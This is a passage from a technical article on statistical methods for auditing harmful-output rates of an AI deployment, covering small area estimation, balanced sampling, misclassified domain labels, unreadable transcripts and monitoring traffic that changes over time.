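Statisticians who use these models reasonably reply that the estimates are better across the domains as a whole. Rao and colleagues cite a comparison of Canadian unemployment estimates with a much larger household survey, in which the model-based estimates had much smaller relative errors than the direct ones. They also note that, if the model is valid, the gap between the model-based and design-based MSE, averaged over domains, shrinks to zero as the number of domains grows. An organisation with 60 domains can use the reported error as a fair summary of all its estimates, but if it has only six, one unusual domain can make that summary wrong.

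When samples are tiny, the model may also be the only usable option. If reviewers had read only ten transcripts from the domain with a true rate of 4%, the direct estimate would have a standard error of 6.2 points. The model-based estimate, with σ at 1 point, would have a typical error of 2.8 points, so it would be more accurate even in a domain that the model predicts badly. But it would average 1.3%, with a reported error of 0.95 points, so readers would have no reason to suspect a problem. A smaller error is little help to an auditor if the estimate hardly responds to the domain's own labels.

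The model's advantage disappears as reviews accumulate. For a departure of 3 points, the direct estimate becomes more accurate at about 310 reviews if σ is 1 point, and at about 74 if σ is 0.7. The smaller the σ the planner assumes, the fewer reviews an unusual domain needs before its direct estimate is more accurate than the model's.

### Estimating the design-based error

An organisation could try to report the design-based MSE for each domain. Lahiri and Pramanik (2019), in *Evaluation of Synthetic Small-area Estimators Using Design-based Methods*, point out the advantage of applying the same model-free standard to both kinds of estimate. But v is unknown, and the sample provides only d, the gap between the direct estimate and the prediction, which includes sampling error.

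Rao and colleagues give an unbiased estimator for the case where the prediction and σ are known. It simplifies to

ψ(2γ−1) + (1−γ)²d²

When γ is below one half, the left-hand term is negative, so a small gap makes the whole estimate negative. Suppose reviewers read 50 transcripts from a domain whose true rate is the predicted 1%, and σ is 1 point, so that γ is 0.34. If they find one harmful transcript or none, which happens 91% of the time, the estimated MSE is negative. If they find two, the estimated root MSE jumps to 1.8 points, when the true value is 0.47. In this example the estimator is useless in nearly every sample, even though it is unbiased over repeated samples.

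*Small Area Estimation of General Indicators in Off-Census Years* (2025) prefers the model-based MSE because the available design-based estimators are "often highly unstable". Rao and colleagues propose averaging the two, with a weight of γ on the design-based estimate and 1−γ on the model-based one. Another version replaces γ with its square root, which gives the design-based estimate more weight. Both versions use the model-based estimate alone if the average is negative.

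In the example with 194 reviews, if the direct estimate is exactly 4%, the compromises give errors of 1.1 and 1.3 points. Both are much closer to the real error of 1.7 points than the model's figure of 0.5 is. The compromises help least in domains with few reviews, because γ is then small and the compromise is mostly the model's figure.

*Estimation of randomisation mean square error in small area estimation* creates synthetic populations, calculates the true design-based MSE by drawing many samples from them, and models that error as a function of statistics that are also available in the real sample. An organisation with judge labels on its whole log could build such populations from those labels, but the populations would omit any harm that the judge misses.

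### Protecting an unusual domain

No estimator reliably reveals the error in a single domain, so the audit plan has to limit the damage in advance. The simplest protection is the minimum of about 240 reviews that the plan already sets for every domain. For example, the model might predict 0.2% for the coding agent, with σ at 1 percentage point, when the true rate is 3.2%.

| Coding agent's reviews | Weight on its own data | Average estimate | Real error (points) |
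|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (minimum-size rule) | 0.75 | 2.45% | 1.86 |
| 239 (with the floor) | 0.92 | 2.97% | 1.08 |

With the floor, nearly all of the remaining error is sampling error, which an interval around the direct estimate can show. A floor of this size guarantees that a bad domain will be visible, but it doesn't make the estimate of that domain's rate precise.

The organisation should also report the direct and model-based estimates side by side, together with the prediction and the weight. If reviewers find 12 harmful transcripts among the 297 in the earlier example, the direct estimate is 4.0%, with a Wilson interval from 2.3% to 6.9%. The model-based estimate is 3.3%, with a nominal interval from 2.3% to 4.3%. A reader who saw only the model-based figures would think a rate of 6% was ruled out, although the direct interval includes it. The direct interval also excludes the prediction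 of 1%, which is a good reason to rely on the direct estimate for this domain.

Heavier-tailed random effects build some of this caution into the model. Under a normal distribution, a departure of three or four times σ is almost impossible, so the model attributes much of any large gap to sampling error. A Student's t distribution allows occasional large departures. With three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, a direct estimate of 4% gives a model-based estimate of 3.5% in the 297-review example and 3.1% in the 194-review one, compared with 3.25% and 2.5% under the normal distribution. However, the analyst has to choose how heavy the tails are, because six domains provide almost no information about this.

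A second round of reviews costs more but resolves the doubt. Under the model, the gap between a domain's direct estimate and its predicted rate has a standard deviation of √(σ²+ψ), or 1.15 points with 297 reviews. The organisation could order more reviews whenever the gap exceeds two standard deviations, which here means at least ten harmful transcripts. A domain with a true rate of 4% would trigger a second round about three times in four, and 600 further reviews would give an estimate of its rate with a standard error of 0.8 points.

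As with a pilot, including the earlier labels in the average would bias the estimate, and here the bias would be upwards, so the analyst should use only the fresh reviews. The current plan uses all 2,400 reviews at once, so the organisation would need to hold some back or take them from the following month's budget.

### Checking the model with held-out reviews

These protections don't show which model to use, but cross-validation can help. It fits each candidate to part of the sample and compares the resulting estimates with the rest. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, developed a version that works for any estimator and treats the true rates as fixed. They warn against the popular alternative of leaving out one whole area at a time. That method tests how well a model predicts an area with no data, rather than how well it improves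 the estimate for an area with some, and it can rank the candidates in the wrong order.

Kawano and colleagues adapted the method for AI evaluation. Their score takes four steps:

1. Split each domain's labels at random into five parts.
2. Fit the candidate without one part, compare its estimate with the direct estimate from that part, square the difference, and repeat for the other four.
3. Subtract the noise that comes from splitting the sample, using Dong and Li's correction.
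4. Correct for the luck of the sample as a whole, which all five parts share.

The last step matters because a sample with unusually many harmful transcripts tends to have too many in every part. Without the correction, the score favours estimators that stay close to the direct estimate. It is too low by ψ for the direct estimate and too high by ψ for an estimate that uses no labels. Dong and Li show that one sample can't identify this bias when comparing two models, so they bound it and rank the models only when their scores differ by more than the bound. Kawano and colleagues instead estimate the bias by assuming that the fits to parts of the sample centre on the fit to the whole.

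They tested the score on PRISM's 63 domains of rated conversations, where every rating is known. They compared it with a cross-validation score without the corrections and with two designs that split the same number of labels into separate samples for fitting and checking. They used each procedure to select one of seven estimators from a 10% sample. The estimators included direct estimates and models with different covariates. The table shows results over 100 repetitions, with errors in points on the 1-to-100 rating scale.

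| Procedure | Error of the chosen estimator | Rank correlation with the true order | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 1.54 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Plain cross-validation | 1.53 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Separate samples, 50/50 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| Separate samples, 80/20 | 1.68 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Plain cross-validation worked just as well for choosing between candidates, so the corrections are mainly useful for making the reported error more accurate. An organisation that believed the plain score would think its estimates were four times worse than they were and might buy reviews it didn't need. Dong and Li's bound was too conservative to rank any pair of candidates in this test.

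The corrected score can still be inaccurate in a single sample. In Kawano and colleagues' example, it ranked all seven estimators correctly but put the best one's error at 1.09 points, while that estimator's typical error over repeated samples was 1.53. The score there used 6,837 labels and averaged over 63 domains. For one domain and a simple model, the score is nearly the same as the unbiased estimator of the design-based MSE, so it is just as noisy and can also be negative. With six domains and few harmful transcripts, it could probably reveal a very poor model but not which of two similar models is better.

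The average can also hide a large error in the domain that matters. Kawano and colleagues weighted the domains by traffic, and in the running example school tutoring has 0.05% of the traffic. If its error were 1.7 points and every other domain's were 0.4, the traffic-weighted score would be 0.40 even if it were measured perfectly. Weighting the domains equally would raise the score to 0.78, still less than half of school tutoring's error.

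## Drawing the planned sample when domain labels are uncertain

The audit plan includes six samples, ranging from 239 coding agent transcripts to 861 companionship transcripts. To draw them, the organisation needs domain indicators, which are variables recorded for every transcript in the sampling frame that show whether it belongs to a given domain. If every log entry has a correct product code, auditors can group the month's log by product and take a simple random sample of the planned size from each group. This is stratified sampling, which guarantees each domain its planned number of reviews.

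### Overlapping domains

The organisation may also want rates by language and by type of user, in which case each transcript belongs to a product, a language and a user group at the same time. Drawing a separate sample from every combination would take too many reviews, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of domains. Six products, 40 languages and ten user groups make 56 domains and 2,400 combinations. One review of each combination would use up the whole budget, and every product would get 400 reviews regardless of its planned sample size.

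Falorsi and Righi describe the same problem in Italy's structural business statistics. European rules require estimates for 465 classes of economic activity, 395 combinations of activity group and firm size, and 961 combinations of activity division and region. These add up to 1,821 domains, but crossing them produces more than 37,000 strata that contain at least one firm.

Dropping a variable makes the number of strata manageable, but some domains then lose their guaranteed sample. If auditors stratified by product alone, a language used in 0.1% of every product's transcripts would get two or three reviews on average and would get none about one time in 11.

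Balanced sampling can fix the sample size in all 56 domains without fixing it in each combination. As Tillé (2011), in *Ten years of balanced sampling with the cube method*, defines it, a balanced sample reproduces known population totals exactly once each sampled unit is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection:

Σ (sample) xₖ/πₖ = Σ (population) xₖ

Here πₖ is transcript k's chance of selection and xₖ is any characteristic known for every transcript. Falorsi and Righi set xₖ equal to πₖ for transcripts in a given domain and to zero for all others. The left side then equals the number of sampled transcripts in that domain, and the right side equals the domain's planned sample size. Including one equation per domain fixes the sample size in every domain.

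The planner first needs selection chances that add up to the planned size in every domain. One way is to start with equal chances, scale them to match the planned sizes for products, then for languages, then for user groups, and repeat until all three sets match. Each set of planned sizes must total 2,400 reviews.

### The cube method on a small table

Suppose the log contains six transcripts, one for each combination of two products (companionship and medical information) and three languages, and reviewers can read three. The plan is to read two companionship transcripts and one medical transcript, with each language covered once. Giving each companionship transcript a two-thirds chance of selection and each medical transcript a one-third chance meets the plan on average. *Efficient balanced sampling* (Deville and Tillé, 2004) presents the cube method for drawing a sample with these chances.

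The cube method changes several chances at once, always keeping every domain's total fixed, until each chance is 0 or 1. In this example it takes two steps:

1. Raise the chances of the English companionship and Spanish medical transcripts, and lower those of the Spanish companionship and English medical transcripts by the same amount. Every product and language keeps its total. The chances can move by up to one third, when English companionship reaches 1 and English medical reaches 0. The opposite change can also go as far as one third, so a coin toss decides between them. The table assumes that it picks the first.
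2. The Spanish and Hindi transcripts are still undecided. Raising Hindi companionship and Spanish medical while lowering the other two can go as far as one third, and the opposite change can go as far as two thirds. The method picks the shorter move with probability two thirds and the longer one with probability one third, so every chance stays the same on average. The table assumes the shorter move.

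| Transcript | Starting chance | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship, English | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Companionship, Spanish | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Companionship, Hindi | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Medical, English | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical, Spanish | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Medical, Hindi | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The method gets its name from treating a list of six zeros and ones as a corner of a six-dimensional cube, and the starting chances as a point inside it. Only three of the cube's 64 corners meet the plan, and the method reaches each with probability one third.

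On a real log, the method repeats such moves, and each one decides whether at least one transcript is in the sample. With two sets of domains and whole-number sample sizes, the final sample always matches the plan. With three or more sets, a few transcripts may remain undecided because no further move keeps every total fixed. Tillé describes a "landing phase" that decides these while staying as close to the plan as possible. The number of undecided transcripts never exceeds the number of balancing equations, so an audit with 56 domains would have at most 56.

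The cube method keeps each transcript's planned chance of selection exactly, so auditors know how to weight the transcript within its domain. Tillé explains that redrawing ordinary random samples until one matches the plan is slow and changes the chances of selection, favouring units close to the population average.

Falorsi and Righi tested balanced sampling on 10,392 Italian computer-services firms, using 20 regions and 24 activity-size groups as domains. The sample of 360 firms was only large enough to take one from each non-empty pairing of region and group. Over 500 simulated samples, the balanced designs controlled bias and variability in the small domains better than designs that stratified only by region or only by group.

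The balancing equations can also include the automated judge's flags. The 240 general chat reviews should contain 3.5 flagged transcripts on average, and balancing would keep the number at three or four. Deville and Tillé note that balancing reduces variance more when the outcome correlates more strongly with the balancing variables. In a large domain, the benefit is therefore about the same as that of tuned correction and overlaps with it.

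### Exact and inferred domain indicators

These methods require correct domain labels. *A Unified Approach for Defining Optimal Multivariate and Multi-Domains Sampling Designs* (Falorsi and Righi, 2016) assumes that domain membership is known and in the frame when the planner designs the sample. *Practical Methods for Design and Analysis of Complex Surveys* (Lehtonen and Pahkinen, 2004) makes the same assumption for frames such as population registers. The minimum sample sizes in the audit plan also depend on this assumption.

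An AI deployment's log meets this assumption for only some domains. The system that serves the model can record the product, the API customer and the account type exactly, but it has no field for whether a user wanted medical advice, was a child or was in distress. A classifier has to infer these from the transcript. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* warns that such classifiers make mistakes, especially on nuanced or multilingual conversations.

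Small validation sets are unlikely to measure those mistakes well enough. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* criticises the study that UNU summarises for validating its classifiers on only 149 conversations, on which human annotators often disagreed. A classifier that made no errors on 149 conversations from outside a domain could still wrongly assign up to 2% of such conversations to that domain. A much lower error rate is enough to ruin the estimate for a small domain.

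Official registers contain errors as well. *Exploring a knowledge-based approach to predicting NACE codes of enterprises* cites a Swedish study that found a quarter of firms' registered activity codes wrong in some sectors. In Finland, the error rate for small firms fell from 10% in 2003 to 4% in 2013. Registers can also be slow to record changes. In the Dutch car trade, only 15.9% of true changes in small firms' main activity led to a change of code.

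Statistical offices usually correct classification errors by hand for the largest firms and hope that errors among the rest cancel out. Li, Scholtus and van Delden (2024), in *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics*, cite a case where turnover wrongly included in some industries was not matched by turnover wrongly left out, so the published totals would have been considerably biased.

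Units can also change stratum between selection and data collection. Krapavickaitė (2022) studies this problem for business surveys in *Impact of Stratum Composition Changes on the Accuracy of the Estimates*. In an AI audit, a general chat transcript could become a medical one if the user continued the conversation after the draw. Auditors can prevent this by saving a copy of each transcript when they draw it.

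### Why a small domain fills with other domains' transcripts

School tutoring has so far had its own product code. Suppose instead that pupils use the same interface as everyone else and a classifier identifies the tutoring transcripts. It correctly labels 1,425 of the 1,500 tutoring transcripts (95%), but it also mislabels 0.1% of the 2 million general chat transcripts as tutoring, which adds 2,000 transcripts to the tutoring domain.

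The labelled domain then contains 3,425 transcripts, and 58% of them are foreign. If tutoring has a harmful-output rate of 1% and the misrouted transcripts have general chat's rate of 0.5%, the rate in the labelled domain is

(1,425 × 1% + 2,000 × 0.5%)/3,425 ≈ 0.71%

The effect on general chat is negligible, because it loses 0.1% of its transcripts and gains 75.

The bias grows when tutoring has a serious problem. Although 0.29 points seems tolerable next to a target of 0.5, the labelled domain's rate would be only 2.4% if tutoring's true rate rose to 5%. Misrouting works like shrinkage towards general chat, with a weight of 0.42 on tutoring's own data. In a small area model, that weight rises as reviewers read more transcripts, but here it stays at 0.42 because the additional transcripts come from the same mixture.

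The planned 248 reviews would give the labelled domain's rate a standard error of 0.51 percentage points. If reviewers read all 3,425 transcripts, the standard error would be zero and the estimate would still be 0.71%. Scholtus and van Delden (2020), in *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier*, similarly find that when people use a classifier to count the members of a group, random errors average out as the number of cases grows, but bias can remain.

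Using a classifier's best guess as the domain label can bias estimates of domain averages, however large the dataset. *ℓBISG* (2026), which presents a method for predicting race and ethnicity from names, shows the same problem when analysts assign each person to the most likely group. The average for each assigned group converges on the average of the people assigned to it, which can differ from the true group's average.

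### Recording the true domain

The first remedy is to have reviewers record each transcript's true domain as well as whether it is harmful. About 103 of the 248 tutoring reviews would be of genuine tutoring transcripts. Analysts can estimate tutoring's rate from those alone, which removes the bias from misrouted general chat. But the standard error rises from 0.58 points in the original plan to 0.94. Getting back to 0.58 would take about 590 reviews, including roughly 246 of genuine tutoring transcripts.

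The 75 tutoring transcripts that the classifier missed are harder to deal with. They are in general chat, where each of the 240 sampled transcripts represents about 8,300 others, compared with about 14 for each transcript in the tutoring sample. The general chat sample has less than a 1% chance of including a missed tutoring transcript, but if it did, that one transcript would get about 85% of the weight in tutoring's estimate.

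Survey statisticians call such units stratum jumpers. Xu, Landsman and Graubard (2021), in *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys*, warn that they can cause extreme variation in weights and skew the distribution of estimates, especially in domains with few observations. It is probably better to leave them out and report that the estimate covers only the roughly 95% of tutoring that the classifier catches. Leaving them out causes little bias unless the missed transcripts are harmful much more often than the rest. If 10% of them were harmful, compared with 1% of those caught, the true rate would be 1.45% and the estimate would average 1%.

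### Two-phase sampling

Most of the 590 reviews would be wasted on transcripts that are not tutoring. Two-phase sampling avoids this by checking domains before reviewing for harm. In the first phase, staff draw a large sample and record only each transcript's domain, which may take just a glance at the opening lines. In the second phase, reviewers read a sample of the transcripts whose domain was confirmed. Falorsi and Righi also suggest a first phase to collect domain membership for their optimal designs when the frame lacks it.

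Suppose a domain check costs a tenth as much as a full review. Checking 590 labelled transcripts then costs as much as 59 reviews and yields about 246 that do belong to the domain, which reviewers read in full. The total cost equals that of 305 reviews, 57 more than the original plan, and the standard error returns to 0.58 points.

A first phase can also include a search for missed transcripts where they are most likely to be. Suppose 60 of the missing 75 are among the 5,000 general chat transcripts that scored just below the classifier's cut-off. Checking a random 500 of these would find about six, each representing ten transcripts instead of 8,300. This would use up the budget for another 50 reviews, and the estimate would then cover 99% of tutoring.

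A domain check is this quick only when the domain is obvious early in the conversation, as it usually is with a homework question. Signs that a user is vulnerable may appear only late in a conversation. The check then takes nearly as long as a full review, so two-phase sampling saves little time.

### Correcting with a confusion matrix

If reviewers cannot record domains in every round, analysts can correct the rates with a confusion matrix, which is a table of true domains against assigned ones. In the example, 41.6% of the labelled tutoring transcripts are genuine. If m₁ is the measured rate in labelled tutoring and m₂ the measured rate in general chat, tutoring's corrected rate is

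(m₁ − 0.584m₂)/0.416

With measured rates of 0.71% and 0.5%, this gives 1%. But dividing by 0.416 also magnifies the sampling error. The table compares the remedies and leaves out the 75 missed transcripts.

| Method | Full reviews of labelled tutoring | Separate domain checks | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore misrouting | 248 | 0 | 0.71% | 0.51 |
| Correct with a confusion matrix | 248 | 0 | 1% | 1.4 |
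| Record the true domain | 248 | 0 | 1% | 0.94 |
| Record the true domain, with more reviews | 590 | 0 | 1% | 0.58 |
| Two-phase sampling | 246 | 590 | 1% | 0.58 |

The confusion matrix gives the least precise estimate, even if its entries are known exactly. The estimate also relies on the misrouted transcripts being as harmful as the rest of general chat. This is doubtful, because a classifier is most likely to confuse tutoring with conversations that resemble it.

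With 248 reviews, ignoring the misrouting gives the smallest total error when tutoring's rate is 1%, because that is close to general chat's rate. If tutoring's true rate were 5%, ignoring the misrouting would give a typical error of 2.8 points, compared with 2.1 for recording the true domain. Recording the true domain is the better default because the audit is meant to find domains with high rates.

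Analysts also need to know how many transcripts a domain contains, to weight it in the overall rate and to apply the finite-population correction. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (Meertens, Diks and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to correct counts based on a classifier's labels. The calibration estimator multiplies the number of transcripts with each label by the share of checked transcripts with that label that belong to the domain, then adds the results. The misclassification estimator uses the classifier's error rates to estimate the true count from the labelled counts. With two classes, it is the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction.

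When the checked transcripts are a random sample of the same traffic, the calibration estimator always has a smaller mean squared error than the misclassification estimator. But it can be badly wrong when analysts reuse old checks after a domain's share has changed. Suppose tutoring doubled to 3,000 transcripts while total traffic and the classifier's error rates stayed the same. With last month's shares, the calibration estimator would give about 2,090 transcripts, missing 60% of the increase. The misclassification estimator would give 3,000 if the error rates were known exactly.

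But those error rates are hard to measure. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 20% would take nearly 25,000 checked transcripts from general chat, and a 20% error in that rate would still shift the estimated number of tutoring transcripts by more than 400. By contrast, recording the true domain of 248 labelled transcripts is enough to estimate the genuine share with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. An organisation that reviews tutoring every month should therefore use that month's checks and the calibration estimator.

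Li and colleagues propose a method that can work without known error rates. It treats each unit's true class as hidden and infers it partly from the distribution of a numerical variable, such as turnover. A yes-or-no harm label has no comparable distribution, so the method cannot be applied directly to an audit.

### Accepting random domain sizes

The organisation can also choose not to set sample sizes for some domains in advance. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, where a single daily sample provides estimates by part of the app, viewer's country and age of content. The system stores these details for every sampled item, so staff can calculate a rate for a new group without drawing another sample. The system uses the group's total views as the denominator if the logs record them, and otherwise estimates the denominator from the sample.

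This works when a group makes up a reasonable share of a domain that already has a planned sample. Suppose 20% of companionship transcripts involve users in distress, and reviewers note these transcripts as they read. The 861 companionship reviews would include about 172 such transcripts on average, and usually between 149 and 196. If 3% of them contained harmful output, the standard error of the estimated rate would be about 1.3 percentage points. That is too large to meet the target, but auditors could still detect a rate of 10% among users in distress without extra reviews.

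A simple random sample of 2,400 transcripts from the whole log doesn't work for tiny domains such as school tutoring, which would contribute only about one transcript.

### Transcripts that nobody can review

Some transcripts are missing from the frame or unreadable once drawn, because a contract forbids human review, the product stores nothing or the user has deleted the conversation. The ChatGPT study that UNU summarises excluded business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who were not logged in. According to Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, the study also excluded deleted conversations, users who had opted out of training, and deactivated or banned accounts. A harm audit with the same exclusions would have no data on children and would probably underestimate misuse, since misuse is a common reason for banning an account.

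Auditors usually replace a transcript they can't read with another draw. This restores the number of reviews, but the replacements all come from readable traffic, so the estimate still describes only that traffic. Missing transcripts also disturb a balanced sample, and INSEE, France's statistical institute, considers balanced sampling most useful when it expects little non-response. If 10% of companionship transcripts are unreadable, auditors can initially draw 957 to get about 861 readable ones, but they should still report the missing share.

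That share limits how precisely the audit can estimate the domain's rate of harmful transcripts. If 3% of the readable 90% are harmful, the domain's rate could be anywhere from 2.7%, if none of the unreadable transcripts are harmful, to 12.7%, if all of them are. Reviewing more readable transcripts doesn't narrow this range. Narrowing it requires an assumption, such as that unreadable transcripts are harmful at most twice as often as readable ones, which would put the domain's rate at 3.3% or less.

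An automated judge may provide some evidence if the privacy terms allow machine processing. UNU describes a "data clean room" in which researchers ran pre-approved queries that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. An organisation could use a similar system to compare the judge's flag rates in readable and unreadable traffic. Suppose the judge flagged 7% of the unreadable companionship transcripts and 3.67% of the others. If its error rates were the same in both groups, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the unreadable transcripts' harmful-output rate at 6.7% and the whole domain's at about 3.4%. Without human labels, nobody could check whether the error rates were the same.

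### Samples made up of complaints and flags

Complaints and safety flags bring some harmful transcripts to reviewers but miss others that are just as harmful. Suppose harmful companionship transcripts are five times as likely to lead to a complaint as harmless ones. If 3% of all companionship transcripts were harmful, about 13% of those in the complaint queue would be. Analysts could correct for this difference if they knew the factor of five, but they can't estimate it from the queue alone because the queue contains no transcripts without complaints.

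The factor probably also differs between domains. Dobi and colleagues note that people often don't report harmful content, sometimes because they were looking for it. They found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports. A domain may have few complaints because it has little harm or because its users don't report it.

Selection bias can be large even when selection seems only weakly related to the outcome. In the PRISM experiment, Kawano and colleagues oversampled the responses that users had rejected. The correlation between being sampled and the user's rating was only about 0.03, but the bias in average satisfaction was comparable to that of a typical online opt-in survey panel.

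Correcting the estimates with an automated judge does not remove this bias, because the correction assumes that the judge's errors in the sample are typical of those in the whole population. On a scale of 1 to 100, users rated the responses they chose about 28 points higher than the others, but the judge's scores for the two groups differed by only about 5 points. The judge therefore missed most of the difference that determined which responses were in the sample. Kawano and colleagues add that one can't verify either the selection process or a model of it from the labels alone.

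Complaints can still be part of a valid audit if auditors treat them as a separate stratum and randomly sample the remaining transcripts. Suppose companionship receives 300 complaints a month, of which 120 concern harmful transcripts, and the other 59,700 transcripts include 1,680 harmful ones. If reviewers used 300 of the domain's 861 reviews to check every complaint, its standard error would rise from 0.58 to 0.69 percentage points, because 93% of the harmful transcripts are outside the complaints. Neyman allocation would assign only about 13 reviews to complaints.

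If a support team already reads every complaint and applies the same written policy, the audit can use the team's labels instead of reviewing those complaints again. The organisation could then use all 861 reviews on transcripts without complaints, which would reduce the standard error from 0.58 to 0.56 points.

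## Audits of traffic that keeps changing

The audit plan covers one month's log. By the time reviewers finish reading their sample, the organisation may have released a new model or gained different users. How much this matters depends on whether the organisation wants to know last month's rate, the rate its system tends to produce, or next month's rate.

### Last month's log, the process and next month's log

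The rate in last month's logged transcripts is a fixed number that auditors could find by reading every transcript. The process rate is the long-run rate that the same system would produce under the same kind of use, and last month's log is one outcome of that process. If school tutoring's process rate is 1%, a month of 1,500 transcripts contains 15 harmful ones on average, but 11 or 19 would not be unusual. A forecast of next month's rate has to allow for chance variation in that month too, and for any change in the process.

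The finite-population correction is appropriate only for estimating the rate in last month's log. Reading every tutoring transcript in that log removes the sampling error in this estimate but leaves a standard error of 0.26 percentage points for the process rate. Without the correction, tutoring needs 396 reviews instead of 314, and the direct plan for all six domains needs 2,822 reviews instead of 2,689. The table shows what each target requires in school tutoring.

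| Target | Reviews for a typical error of 0.5 points | Error after reading all 1,500 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Last month's log | 314 | 0 |
| Process rate | 396 | 0.26 |
| Next month's log, process unchanged | 539 | 0.36 |
| Next month's log, process typically moves by 0.3 points | 1,054 | 0.47 |

If the underlying rate typically changed by more than about 0.34 points a month, even auditing all of this month's traffic would not estimate next month's rate precisely enough to meet the target. Large domains face the same problem. A change of 0.3 points would raise the number of reviews companionship needs from 1,164 to about 1,880.

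Repeat users also matter more for the process rate than for the log's rate, because ten transcripts from one pupil contain less information about future pupils than ten from different pupils. If the 1,500 transcripts came from 150 pupils with ten each, and labels for the same pupil had a correlation of 0.1, the estimated process rate would have a standard error of 0.35 points even if auditors read every transcript.

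Kawano and colleagues target the finite population and use the correction. They point out that this target needs no assumptions about a wider population, so it stays meaningful when systems and users change. A rate for March still describes March accurately, which suits an organisation reporting how many people its system harmed. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards institute. They distinguish accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the broader universe of similar questions, and say the two need different calculations.

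The organisation in the running example wants to know which domains to fix, so it should target the process rate and drop the correction. Under the minimum-size rule, companionship then needs 873 reviews, medical information 588 and school tutoring 297. That leaves 214 for each of the other three domains, down from about 240.

### What changes between audits

The allocation depends on the anticipated rates p, the between-domain spread σ, the relationship between the judge's averages and human labels, and the sampling frame. The table shows which of these each kind of change in traffic is likely to invalidate.

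| Change | Anticipated rates | Spread σ | Judge's relationship to human labels | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | In every domain | Probably | Probably, if the new model phrases harm differently | No |
| New system prompt | Where the prompt applies | Yes, if one domain moves alone | Possibly | No |
| Different mix of users | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Domain sizes change |
| New domain | None exists yet | Untested there | Untested there | Yes |
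| People adapting to safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if they move to unlogged channels |

A new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the AI) can change σ even if it affects only one product. If a new prompt raised companionship's rate from 3% to 5% and the other rates stayed the same, the standard deviation of the six rates would rise from 1.1 to 1.8 points. A planner still using the old σ would give the statistical model's prediction too much weight, mainly in companionship.

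A domain's harmful-output rate can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose 20% of companionship transcripts involve users in distress and have a harmful-output rate of 7%, while the rest have a rate of 2%. The domain's rate is then 3%. If the share of users in distress doubles, the domain's rate rises to 4%, even though the rate within each group is unchanged. If reviewers record distress, the analyst can distinguish this change in traffic from a change in the model, because reweighting the new labels to the earlier mix gives 3% again.

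Adaptation is harder to detect because people who learn to get past a safeguard may also get past the judge. Suppose companionship's true rate rises from 3% to 5% while the judge's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%. The judge's average then falls from 3.67% to 3.45%. An analyst using the old relationship between the judge's average and the true rate would conclude that the true rate had dropped to about 2.8%, and could discover the error only with new human labels.

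### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest handles changing traffic by measuring it every day. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe estimates the share of views, rather than items, that goes to content that breaks a policy. As views stream in, it draws a fixed number of items, favouring those with many views and high risk scores. Items too new to have a score get a typical one, so they can still be sampled. A language model labels the sample, and people check a random subset. Labelling this way costs less than a tenth as much as human review, so each policy area can have 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day.

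Over a year of production in three policy areas, sampling by risk score produced between 6 and 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Unequal weights have a cost, which the dashboards show as the effective sample size. If aᵢ is the weight of label i, this is

(Σaᵢ)²/Σaᵢ²

For example, 100 labels with a weight of 1 and 100 with a weight of 9 have an effective sample size of about 122. But when Dobi and colleagues simulated stale risk scores, the effective sample size hardly changed, even though the confidence intervals became 27% wider under moderate drift and 63% wider under severe drift, because the sample contained fewer violations. The system's owners therefore also watch the number of violations.

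Over 500 trials of that simulation, the average estimate was within 0.3% of the true value, because the weights correct for whatever scores the sampling used. A stale judge is riskier as a covariate in a small area model, because its errors shift the model's predictions.

For alerts, the system compares seven-day averages. If the daily 95% interval extends a fraction h of the rate on either side of the estimate, the smallest week-to-week change the system will detect 80% of the time is about 0.76h. Typical configurations detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the rate. The formula assumes errors on different days are independent. If the errors on every pair of days in a week had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the weekly average would be 2.8 times as large, so Dobi and colleagues check the thresholds against past fluctuations.

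Staff investigate an alert before accepting the change as real. The system labels the same items again, and policy experts examine the violations that most influence the estimate. If the labeller caused the change, staff correct the data for the affected days. In many policy areas, ambiguous policy decisions and shifts in topics, which extra labels do not fix, cause more of the daily movement than sampling error does. For very rare violations, one remedy is to pool the data over a week.

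The daily sample is large enough to cover every segment without a planned size for any of them. If sampling ignored risk, a segment with school tutoring's share of traffic would get about 24 of the 50,000 labels a day, or 165 a week. With a human budget of 2,400 reviews a month, it would get about one a month. An organisation can reasonably combine the approaches, using a daily judge-labelled sample as an alarm and human reviews with planned domain sizes for the estimates. The alarm will miss harm that the judge can't recognise.

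Human reviews alone do not reliably detect increases. With 861 companionship reviews in each of two months, a standard test would miss a rise from 3% to 5% about 44% of the time.

### Pooling months and modelling change

A rolling sample combines the latest rounds into one estimate. *Spatio-Temporal Change of Support Modeling with R* (2019) uses the American Community Survey, whose multi-year estimates each cover a period ending in the estimate's year. Pooling three months of coding agent reviews, at 214 a month, gives 642. If all are clean, the organisation can rule out rates above about 0.5%, compared with 1.4% from one month. But the pooled estimate is slow to reflect changes. If the rate jumped from 0.2% to 3% in the latest month, the three-month average would be 1.1%. So rolling samples suit domains that have been stable, and the window should restart when a new model arrives.

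Time-series small area models use earlier rounds without treating them as equal to the latest one. The best-known version, which Rao and Yu published in 1994, extends the Fay–Herriot model to domain i in month t:

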